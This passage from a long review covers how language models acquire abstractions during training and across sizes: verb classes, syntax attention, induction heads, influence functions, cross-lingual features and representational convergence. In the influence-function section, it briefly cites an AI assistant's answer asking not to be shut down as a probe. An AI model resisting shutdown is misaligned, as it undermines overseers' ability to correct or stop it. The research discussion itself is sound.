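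Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. They cite abrupt changes in continuous scores, the loss on individual examples and internal activity. But these changes occurred within single training runs, with a fixed number of parameters, so they don't show that the jumps between model sizes were real. Barez and colleagues also say that researchers still can't tell which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

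### Verbs and their classes

"Give" and "go" can both be followed by "to", but we give things to a family and go to an airport. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied how GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, learns which nouns fit which verbs. They compared 35 verbs like "give" with 36 like "go" across 450 checkpoints. They also compared verbs like "speak" with verbs like "spray"; both kinds take "with".

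The two hypotheses come from research on children. If abstraction comes first, the model should learn early that verbs of giving take nouns for people, and only later learn what is specific to "sell" or "grant". If stored examples come first, it should learn a separate set of nouns for each verb, and verb classes should appear later, as those sets start to overlap.

For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions for the next word over many sentences, such as "Toby accordingly goes to the". They then measured how far apart the predictions for two verbs were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

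D = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and H is the average surprise, in bits, at a word drawn from the set in brackets. Suppose the model gives "family" a probability of 0.8 and "airport" 0.2 with "sell", and the reverse with "walk". The mixture of the two sets gives each word 0.5 and has an H of 1 bit, while each verb's set has an H of 0.72 bits, so D is 0.28 bits. If the two sets were identical, D would be zero. D changes smoothly with the probabilities, so all-or-nothing scoring can't cause a jump in it.

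In the first comparison, the two classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ, while in the second, both changes began at the same time. The gap between the classes peaked at step 3,000 for "give" and "go" and at step 1,000 for "speak" and "spray", but verbs in the same class kept moving apart until training ended at step 400,000.

A lead of 50 steps is small, and the statistical test for classes might detect a slight but consistent difference sooner than an average distance would. Jian and Manning's comparison with a simulated learner is more convincing. The learner they built only counts which words appear near each verb in the same training text. In this learner, verbs like "give" first moved apart individually, then came back together as their counts overlapped, and the classes became distinct only after that. GPT-2 did not go through this stage.

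Jian and Manning then tested whether models learn which verbs need an object, as "astounded" does and "fallen" doesn't, and how relative clauses work. After "The person that Optimus spoke with", the model shouldn't predict another noun, because "the person" is already the one Optimus spoke with, but it should predict one after "The person thinks that Optimus spoke with".

| What the model distinguishes | When it begins to do so |
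|---|---|
| Verbs that need an object from those that don't | Before step 100 |
| Classes of verbs by the nouns that follow them | After step 100 |
| Relative clauses with verbs like "speak" | About step 950 |
| Relative clauses with verbs like "give" | About step 1,900 |

The order was the same in three training runs, and each distinction stayed near zero until it began to form. This is good evidence for separate stages. But the model applied the relative clause pattern to one class of verbs long before the other, so it did not learn relative clauses as one general rule. Its early abstractions covered groups of words rather than the whole language.

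Models may also learn the class before individual verbs because they see more evidence about it. Every sentence with any of the 35 verbs provides evidence about the class, but only sentences with "grant" provide evidence about "grant". The accumulation account predicts this order, because the class is useful more often than any one verb. Jian and Manning acknowledge that frequency might also explain the order of the stages. Their result is harder to reconcile with Branwen's picture of a network that first memorises and later finds the rule, at least for patterns as common as these.

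Jian and Manning tested only one model size, so they couldn't tell whether larger models learn the classes sooner or better. But a model with 124 million parameters formed the classes in less than 1 per cent of its training, so this kind of abstraction doesn't require a large model.

### Syntax and a sudden drop in the loss

Jian and Manning studied only predictions, but Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, also looked inside the model. They trained BERT from three random starting points. When BERT fills in the missing word "nests" in a phrase like "builds ugly nests", some attention heads focus on the adjective "ugly" and others on the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues measured how accurately this attention picks out the grammatical links between words.

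In every run, the loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Attention to grammatical neighbours spiked at the start of the drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the model's grammar scores began to rise sharply. The grammar test checks whether the model gives a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in each pair of nearly identical sentences. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous scores.

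To date each jump, they looked for the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + d) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − d)]

where f is the score and d is a fixed number of steps. This finds the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply. Almost any curve has such a point, so the formula can date a jump but can't prove that there was one. The better evidence is that the changes fell within the same narrow period in all three runs.

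Chen and colleagues also penalized a model during training whenever it attended to a word's grammatical neighbours. This model never developed the more complex grammatical abilities. When they rewarded the same attention instead, the loss fell earlier but ended up higher than in the ordinary model.

This goes further than an intervention on a finished model because it tests whether the attention pattern is necessary for learning. However, a word's grammatical neighbours are often the best clues to what the word is, so the penalty may have impaired learning by hiding those clues, whether or not the model needed a representation of grammar. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between the strength of the pattern and grammatical ability across models trained from different random starting points, which is surprising if the pattern is as important as the intervention suggests.

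Unexpectedly, when Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the model later did better than an ordinary BERT, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. They concluded that attention to grammar competes with another useful strategy, which appeared at about step 6,000 in models trained with the penalty throughout. The timing of a jump can therefore depend on what else the model is learning.

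### Predicting when induction heads form

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tried to predict when induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, would form. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters and also studied public Pythia models with up to 7 billion. In each model, they measured how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous appearance. Although this measure is continuous, it rose abruptly during training.

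They varied the context size, C, which is the number of tokens a model reads at once, and the batch size, B, which is the number of such sequences it processes before each update to its parameters. The number of updates before induction heads form was roughly

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The amount of text the model has read by then is U × B × C tokens. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives these results:

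| Batch size | Updates before the heads form | Tokens read by then |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 512 | 780 | 407 million |

With a larger batch, the jump comes after fewer updates but more text, so it is risky to compare jumps between models by step number alone. Step 1,000 in GPT-2 and step 20,000 in BERT may involve very different amounts of text.

The predicted and observed amounts of text had a correlation of 0.986. Aoyama and colleagues tried three factors and left model size out of the formula because it was the only one with no significant effect. A 7-billion-parameter model does not form induction heads noticeably sooner than a small one, although models generally need at least two layers to form them.

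The heads also form only when copying helps predict the training text. Models that read no more than 16 tokens at a time never formed them, probably because few patterns repeat within 16 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues then trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token was repeated and how often the same token followed it as before. When the same token followed only 10 per cent of the time, no heads formed, however often the first token was repeated. This supports the prediction account, since the heads did not form where they would have done little to lower the loss.

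The formula makes it possible to test the threshold account on a new training run. But Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to observations rather than deriving it from a theory. It also describes a threshold in training that seems to be the same for models of very different sizes, so it can't explain why larger models would be more abstract.

### Gradual changes and a doubtful transition

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compared the log-probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at successive checkpoints. Accuracy on different kinds of grammar improved at different times, while the loss on web text fell smoothly. In most cases, the gap between the log-probabilities widened as accuracy rose, so these improvements did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

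Some internal structure develops gradually. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined how language models represent numbers, including whether they are odd or even and what their last digit is. Both the representations and the accuracy of probes for them grew smoothly from the start of training. The abrupt change that Song and colleagues found in Pythia was only partial. A third measure, the rate at which activity contracts as it passes through the layers, became positive without a jump.

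Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that even a tiny model goes through a phase transition. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. At each checkpoint, they had it write text and counted each word as correct if it appeared in the plays. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training text), the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply, but the loss showed no jump.

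Hong and Hong's main evidence is a change in how evenly correct and incorrect words are spread through the text. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio started near 1 and later fell below it. For incorrect words, it started below 1 and rose towards it. They take this as a sign that the model had reorganised itself.

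A simple improvement in spelling would have much the same effect. If each of the 21 words is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − p. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. The two ratios therefore mostly measure the share of correct words.

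The word lengths have a similar weakness, because a word counts as correct only if all its letters are right. Steady progress on single letters would therefore produce a late, steep rise in correct long words. Hong and Hong intended to answer Schaeffer and colleagues by using continuous measures, but these measures start from an all-or-nothing judgement of each word. Their results show that small models improve in recognisable stages, but are weak evidence for a phase transition.

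### Equal models, unequal abilities

Researchers often train only one model of each size, but the result depends partly on the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. *Convergent Evolution* describes small models trained to add three-digit numbers. With one seed, accuracy on new sums jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, but with another seed and the same training method, it stayed at chance.

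For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models generally rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped at the size where success became more common than failure.

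To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups, they scored models by the loss on the worst digit of each answer instead. The groups remained, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation does not cover this case, and the difference between a model that has the ability and one that lacks it is real.

The way researchers summarise such results can hide a jump or create one. Suppose that every model scores either 0 or 100, and that the share of successful models at six increasing sizes is 10, 25, 40, 60, 75 and 90 per cent. The average score rises in the same gradual steps, which hides the fact that no individual model scores in between. The median score jumps from 0 to 100 between the third and fourth sizes, although the share of successful models rose by only 20 percentage points. A researcher who trained one model per size would have a 46 per cent chance of seeing failures up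 to some size and successes at every larger one, and this apparent jump would often be in the wrong place.

The average score can fall even as the successful models get better. Suppose the share of successful models drops from 60 to 40 per cent, but their typical score rises from 70 to 90. If the other models score zero, the average falls from 42 to 36. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern over some ranges of model size in a counting task. Averaging can also distort training curves. If each run improves suddenly but at a different step, the average over runs will rise gradually.

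There was still a threshold in size. Models with one layer were perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but they never handled longer ones at any width that Zhao and colleagues tried. Successful models appeared abruptly at three layers or, when the depth was fixed, at two attention heads per layer. A majority of models succeeded only at larger sizes, so a study with one model per size would tend to place the threshold too high. This mix of successes and failures near the threshold also fits the physicists' expectation that results vary most between runs near a transition.

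Zhao and colleagues used partly retrained models because training large language models hundreds of times was impractical. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized the parameters in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained the models further on a mixture of news and exam questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the smaller models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The larger models all scored around 25 per cent or higher.

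That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models made five passes through the training text and the smaller ones only two. The models that scored near zero failed because they didn't give a valid choice, so the two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the format. Adding exam questions had a similar effect to adding parameters. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the training mixture, most of the smaller models failed, but above 20 per cent, all of them reached about the level of guessing or better.

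Their experiment on English questions is more relevant to abstract grammar. To turn "My unicorn does move" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. A model that sees only simple sentences could learn either to move the main verb's auxiliary, which is the English rule, or to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn that doesn't swim does move". The English rule gives "Does my unicorn that doesn't swim move?", while the other rule moves "doesn't".

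Zhao and colleagues trained models on artificial English in which the example questions fitted both rules. Of the other sentences, 90 per cent had a structure that favoured the English rule. The three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on sentences where the two rules give different answers, and few followed either rule consistently. Most of the six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently followed the wrong rule.

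This counts against the error-reduction account for this task, because a noisy version of the English rule should become more accurate with size rather than turn into a different rule. Extra layers made the models more systematic and made them likely, but not certain, to learn the right abstraction.

Such splits seem to be unusual in ordinary training. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found that performance and internal representations were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen, the loss on the training text formed a single smooth group, even though the exam results split. So models can have nearly the same average loss even when only some of them have an ability. This is compatible with the prediction account, because the ability may have little effect on that loss. In the experiment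 on English questions, both rules predicted the example questions equally well.

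## What differs inside small and large models

Test scores and average loss aren't enough to determine whether larger models represent language more abstractly, so researchers also compare the internals of models of different sizes. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a larger model has usually also used more training computation and reached a lower loss, and its training text may differ.

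### Which training texts would change an answer

One approach uses influence functions, a technique that statisticians introduced in the 1970s. An influence function estimates how much more probable a model's answer to a question would become if we added one more copy of a passage to its training data. This doesn't require retraining the model.

The simplest case is a model whose only parameter is the average of 100 numbers. If the average is 10 and we add the number 60, the influence function estimates that the average will rise by (60 − 10)/100 = 0.5. The true new average is 1,060/101, or about 10.495, so the estimate is very close. For a language model, the formula is

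change in f ≈ −(1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L

where f is the log-probability of the answer and N is the number of training texts. ∇L lists how the loss on the added text would change if we nudged each parameter, and ∇f does the same for the answer. H records how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move, and its inverse shrinks any change that would spoil the model's predictions on other text. A text has a large influence if the changes that make it more predictable also make the answer more probable.

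Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains how the training texts that most influence a model's answer can indicate abstraction. If the model splices its answers together from training texts, the most influential ones should contain nearly the same sentences as the answer. If they share only a theme with it, the model has probably learned something more general.

### Shared words and shared themes

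H has an entry for every pair of parameters, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found a fast approximation and applied it to four Anthropic models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most answers, they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each. The table gives some of the influential passages for the smallest and largest models.

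| Answer | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant asks not to be shut down | News about an Israeli coalition, with the phrase "continue existing" | A scene from a novel in which a ship's computer asks why the crew must leave it |
| The solution to a word problem about selling clips | A court case about the clips on a lift | A worked example about average numbers of friends |
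| A spoof account of Canada's prime minister, mentioning the band Nickelback | A post about Nickelback | A satire about Brexit on a Scottish island |
| Code for a standard search method, with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same method in another programming language |

Grosse and colleagues chose some of these passages because they were better illustrations, though they ranked only second or third in influence. But the longer lists of influential passages show the same pattern. For the shutdown answer, the small model's top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the answer but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. For the spoof, the small model's top 50 all contained keywords from the text, while the large model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news and parodies.

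The difference was much smaller for simple facts. When the answer was that economists often measure inflation with the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's influential passages often contained that fact.

Grosse and colleagues also tested whether influence crosses languages. They took the ten English passages that most influenced each of two texts, the shutdown answer and a text about water. They then translated the two texts into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same passages influenced the translations. The passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with each increase in model size.

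This nearly fits the definition of an abstract representation, since what the large model learns from an English passage would carry over to another language. But the small model may know very little Korean or Turkish. In that case, the result shows that the larger model has learned two more languages, but not whether a small model that knew them well would keep them separate.

### How far to trust the influence scores

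Retraining the models to check the estimates would have taken too much compute. Grosse and colleagues instead checked them against how a finished model would change if it were trained further on one text, with a penalty keeping its parameters and other predictions close to where they were. An influential text is therefore one that the finished model would learn from, but it may not have taught the model the answer originally. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits and wholesale changes to a model's representations, which are the events that matter most to the threshold account.

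The choice of answers may also exaggerate the contrast between sizes. Many of the answers came from an AI assistant built on a larger model than any of the four, so the smallest model probably gave their wording the lowest probability. Any passage containing a word will help a model predict that word if the model gives it a low probability, but can barely help if the probability is already high. If the small model gives "Nickelback" a low probability and the large one already predicts a joke of that kind, the small model's list will fill up with passages about the band, whatever else the model represents.

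The scores are consistent with this explanation. In seven pairs of passages printed with their scores, the small model's score is between 2 and 27 times the large model's. Comparing answers to which both models assign equal probability would show how much of the contrast remains. Without that control, the shift from words to themes could be due to either lower loss or greater size.

The evidence for the size trend still comes largely from this one study, and later work has criticised the method more than the trend. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating H, uncertainty about whether further training has settled, and the definition itself, because changing a model's parameters doesn't necessarily change its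 behaviour. But random errors would be unlikely to produce 50 passages of satire for a spoof, so the largest model's results probably reflect something real.

Influence was also surprisingly sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues made up a statement that no model could have been trained on, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Passages that reworded the statement had a strong influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence fell to that of the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin answer. With each pair reversed, it scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

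So even the large model's use of a text can depend heavily on the text's form. Grosse and colleagues add that full training might still connect the two orders in ways influence functions can't detect.

### One concept in three languages

Researchers can also look for shared representations directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model. They trained a second network to reproduce part of the model's computation using 30 million features, most of which are inactive at any one time. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to its answers.

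The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and they activated features for largeness. Separate features represented the language and selected the output word. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

They confirmed this with interventions. When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features found with an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of whichever prompt it was reading. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym features had to be about four times their normal strength before the model switched to synonyms,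 so the intervention pushed the model well outside its usual range. The results are still good evidence that the model uses one mechanism for opposites in all three languages, and that mechanism meets both tests for an abstract representation.

To see how common this is, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many subjects and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated

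overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 1,000 features and share 400 of them, the overlap is 400 out of the 1,600 features active in either paragraph, or 0.25. The researchers compared the result with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, a necessary check because some features are active in almost any text.

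The overlap in features between languages was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends of the model, where it processes and produces particular words. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was largest between Chinese and the two European languages, where similar spelling can't explain the shared features.

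This is probably the clearest evidence that a larger model has a more abstract representation, since the measure directly tests whether activity stays the same when the language changes. But the comparison covers only two models, and Lindsey and colleagues don't separate the effect of size from the effects of training text and loss. If the larger model was also trained on more Chinese text, that could account for some of the gain. The score also depends on the network that extracts the features, because a network with more features may split a shared concept into an English and a Chinese version.

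Lindsey and colleagues also found that the shared features for largeness often have a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, so English seems to act as the default.

### A jump at 410 million parameters

Testing whether shared or abstract features appear gradually as models grow requires more than two model sizes. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) compared all ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model's activity at the end of each of about 26,000 multiple-choice exam questions, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the activity of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model.

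Another language model labelled each feature after reading ten questions that activated it. It then used the label to predict which of ten new questions would activate the feature. The researchers kept only features with a score above 0.9, which allows one false alarm in the ten predictions. The labels include "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Legal Decision-Making Criteria", but also "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis", so not all of them are standard textbook concepts.

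In Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters, fewer than 5 per cent of these features were active. In the model with 410 million parameters, about 95 per cent were. The share of active features jumped at the same model size for biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics, law and philosophy, but rose more unevenly for business. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so a difference in data can't explain the result.

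The jump in nearly every subject at one model size could be an artifact of how Sawmya and colleagues measured the features. A small model's activity has fewer numbers per token than a large one's, so they had to rotate it into the large model's space before looking for the features. When they checked how well this preserved the similarities between questions, the correlation was only 0.34 for the smallest model. It rose sharply from the 410-million-parameter model onwards, which is also where the features appeared. A poor fit would make features from every subject seem to be missing at once. If the jump is real, it is what a single threshold would produce and would be hard to reconcile with gradual accumulation.

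The autoencoder may have made this worse, because it allowed only one active feature per question. If a small model's rotated activity all fell in a narrow region, the same few features would be active for every question and the rest would count as absent. Training a new autoencoder on each small model would show whether it has its own versions of the missing features. Jian and Manning found that a model with 124 million parameters learns classes of verbs, which is another reason to doubt that abstraction in general begins at 410 million.

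Sawmya and colleagues also followed the 12-billion-parameter model through 25 checkpoints.

| Training steps | Change in active features |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Fewer than 3 per cent active |
| By 5,000 | First increase, of 19 percentage points |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | Up 18 points |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | Down 32 points |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | Up 56 points |
| By 143,000 | More than 99 per cent active |

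Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganising its features. It is unlikely to have forgotten a third of these subjects and relearned them soon afterwards. If it was reorganising its features, the curve partly measures how closely an earlier checkpoint resembles the finished model, and the features could have existed earlier in other directions.

Early in training, the largest model scored as low as the small ones, so 12 billion parameters aren't enough by themselves. That would make sense if loss matters more than size. *The Birth of Knowledge* compares sizes only at the end of training, when the larger models also have lower loss. Researchers could test this with the public checkpoints by comparing the features of the finished 160-million-parameter model with those of the largest model at the point when it had the same loss.

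### The layers where wording fades

Researchers can measure the shape of a model's activity without labelled features. The activity for one token may consist of 4,096 numbers, but these numbers don't vary independently. The intrinsic dimension is roughly how many independent numbers we need to describe the activity near a point. A long thread in a room, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although the room has three dimensions.

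We can estimate the number of dimensions a set of points occupies from the distances between neighbours. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the number within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going 2^(1/d) times as far. That is twice as far on a line, 1.41 times as far on a flat sheet, and 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied this method to five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, using passages of 20 tokens. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most layers, far below the models' width of 4,096. In every model it rose to a peak in the middle layers, usually between layers 7 and 20 of 32. The peak largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words, and untrained models didn't have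 one.

At the peak, probes became worse at identifying a sentence's length and which words it contained. Other probes came close to their best accuracy there at detecting whether two neighbouring words had swapped places, whether a random word had replaced a noun or verb, and whether two clauses were in the wrong order. Different models also grouped passages similarly at their peaks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak is where a model first completes an abstract analysis of its input.

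"Abstract" has a weaker meaning here than in the experiment with opposites. The probes show that information about wording becomes harder to access as information about syntax and meaning becomes easier to access. They don't show that two paraphrases produce the same activity. Denning and colleagues found that in their models, sentences with the same form produced more similar activity than sentences with the same meaning.

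Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. All three had the peak, and the performance of the syntax and meaning probes levelled off within it. The peak was higher in larger models, with most of the increase between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The larger models therefore seem to have more of the same kind of structure, which fits gradual accumulation better than a threshold within this range. The three models were trained on the same text but differ in loss, and the peak also grows as a single model is trained.

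Comparing the five original models is useful because they, by contrast, are nearly the same size. Models that predicted the text better tended to reach the peak in an earlier layer, with a correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average surprise. This suggests that loss matters even when size barely varies. However, the correlation comes from only 15 points (three collections of text for each of five models), and the models also differ in training data and design.

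An earlier peak leaves more layers for turning the analysis into a prediction. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) similarly found that the first phase, in which the model combines words into larger meanings, took up fewer layers as training continued. They also found that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension better predicted people's brain activity while listening to or reading language.

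### Are good models converging?

If different models group passages in similar ways, all good models may be approaching the same representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, text and images are the shadows, and models trained on either one learn to represent the reality that produced them.

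Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks and data leaves fewer options.
- A larger model can represent more possible solutions, so it is more likely to include the best one or something close to it.
- Neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency gets stronger with size.

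The first reason is close to the prediction account, since next-token prediction covers many tasks at once. The second involves capacity, as the accumulation account does, but here the extra capacity helps the model find a better solution rather than add rarer skills. The third would explain why a large model doesn't use its extra capacity to become more complicated than necessary.

To compare a language model with a vision model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and the captions that the language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption. The score is the share of captions in the second list that belong to pictures in the first, averaged over all the pictures.

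Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models, and the relation was nearly linear. This supports the prediction account, but the study compared models by prediction performance rather than number of parameters, so it can't show what size adds at a fixed loss. The highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten nearest neighbours per picture, the two models would share an average of 1.6. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

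They also suggest what the models may be converging on. Some training methods give two things similar representations if they occur together more often than chance would predict, as measured by

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If events a and b each occur a tenth of the time, they should coincide 1 per cent of the time by chance. If they coincide 4 per cent of the time, that is four times as often as chance, so the measure is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a camera and a writer each record every event, and neither records two different events the same way, the pictures and the words will coincide exactly as often as the events do. Models of either should therefore learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found roughly this pattern for colours. The similarities they calculated from text and from images both resembled those people perceive.

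The mathematical argument requires that no information is lost in the recording, which is rarely true of a caption. For example, no description fully conveys a total eclipse, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. More detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, which supports the argument. However, the proof applies to models that learn to tell pairs that occurred together from random pairs, which is a different task from next-token prediction.

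### Convergence or an artefact of size?

Some measures of similarity rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is width. When two models are compared on a limited number of examples, some of the numbers in one model's activity will match some of those in the other's by chance. For measures that compare all the activity at once, this chance similarity is roughly proportional to the width divided by the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, it would be roughly 0.05 for two unrelated models with 50 independent numbers each, and nearly twice that with 100.

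The second reason is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers should match, so they often compare every pair and report the best result. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. By chance alone, the highest of 2,304 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that each picture went with the wrong caption, then repeated the calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Only a score well above the shuffled ones counts. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity. Nearest-neighbour measures still showed significant agreement between language and vision models, although the distances to those neighbours didn't agree. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more limited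 hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge on which things are close to one another.

The nearest-neighbour score that Huh and colleagues mainly used is much less affected by width. With k neighbours among n examples, two unrelated models should on average share a fraction k/(n − 1) of those neighbours, whatever their width. For ten neighbours among 1,000 examples, that is 0.01, so a score of 0.16 would be well above chance before any correction for depth. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that performance and similarity are related only when similarity is measured by nearest neighbours, and that researchers still don't agree on what the models are converging to.

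*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, with a philosophical objection. It accepts that models' representations are aligned but rejects the Platonic interpretation, arguing that representations can't converge to the probabilities of events in the world because those probabilities aren't themselves a representation. This objection is partly about wording, since one could say that the models converge on an accurate representation of those probabilities.

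*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a problem with inferring what a pattern of activity represents from when it appears. A pattern that appears for horses and also for cows seen in the dark might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or the combined category of horses and dimly lit cows. Even if the pattern appeared for exactly the same inputs in two models, that wouldn't settle which of these it represents. The paper suggests looking at how a model uses the pattern in a task, which is also what interventions are meant to test.

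### Right answers from fractured parts

Similar neighbours also don't guarantee similar mechanisms. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) challenges the assumption that representations improve with scale, and proposes that ordinary training tends to produce fractured, entangled ones. In a fractured representation, a network handles one idea with several separate, partly redundant pieces. In an entangled one, the pieces affect behaviours that should be independent of each other.

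For example, a fractured model might add numbers in an equation with one mechanism and in a table with another. It could pass tests of both, but correcting an error in one mechanism wouldn't correct it in the other. Neither a benchmark nor a measure of which passages produce similar activity can detect this. The hypothesis is about what training tends to do, so finding a few well-organised mechanisms in a large model wouldn't refute it.

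Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic is less fractured than this in one respect, because the model reuses the same piece of arithmetic in very different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, including in astronomical tables and references to scientific papers. In one reference to volume 36 of a journal, the model was predicting the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

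Within a single sum, though, the model splits the work. To add 36 and 59, it estimates that the total is near 92, separately computes that the last digit is 5, and combines the two results to get 95. Much the same methods could let a model add without learning to carry. Lindsey and colleagues didn't compare this model with a smaller one, so we don't know whether extra size made the arithmetic more unified.

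Zorald Pfaff, the invented president of Astrobia, is a better candidate for a fractured representation. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model uses its lower layers to process a name it has already read and its upper layers to produce a name it is predicting. These layers have separate parameters, so learning about Pfaff in one role needn't update how the model represents him in the other. The model would then have two partial records of one fact. Larger models may not merge these records, since reversing the order in the translation test sharply reduced the influence at different model sizes.

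## Models of writers, readers and users

Text reflects the person who wrote it as well as the things it describes. Branwen included a model of other minds among the things a good predictor needs, and Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the argument in more detail. A writer's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to tell somebody something, which leads to the words. A language model receives only the words, but if it can infer from the start of a document what the writer believes and wants, it can predict the rest better. One of Andreas's examples begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Facts about rutabagas are little help in continuing this, because the model has to predict what else a person with this belief would believe.

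### One fact, two readers

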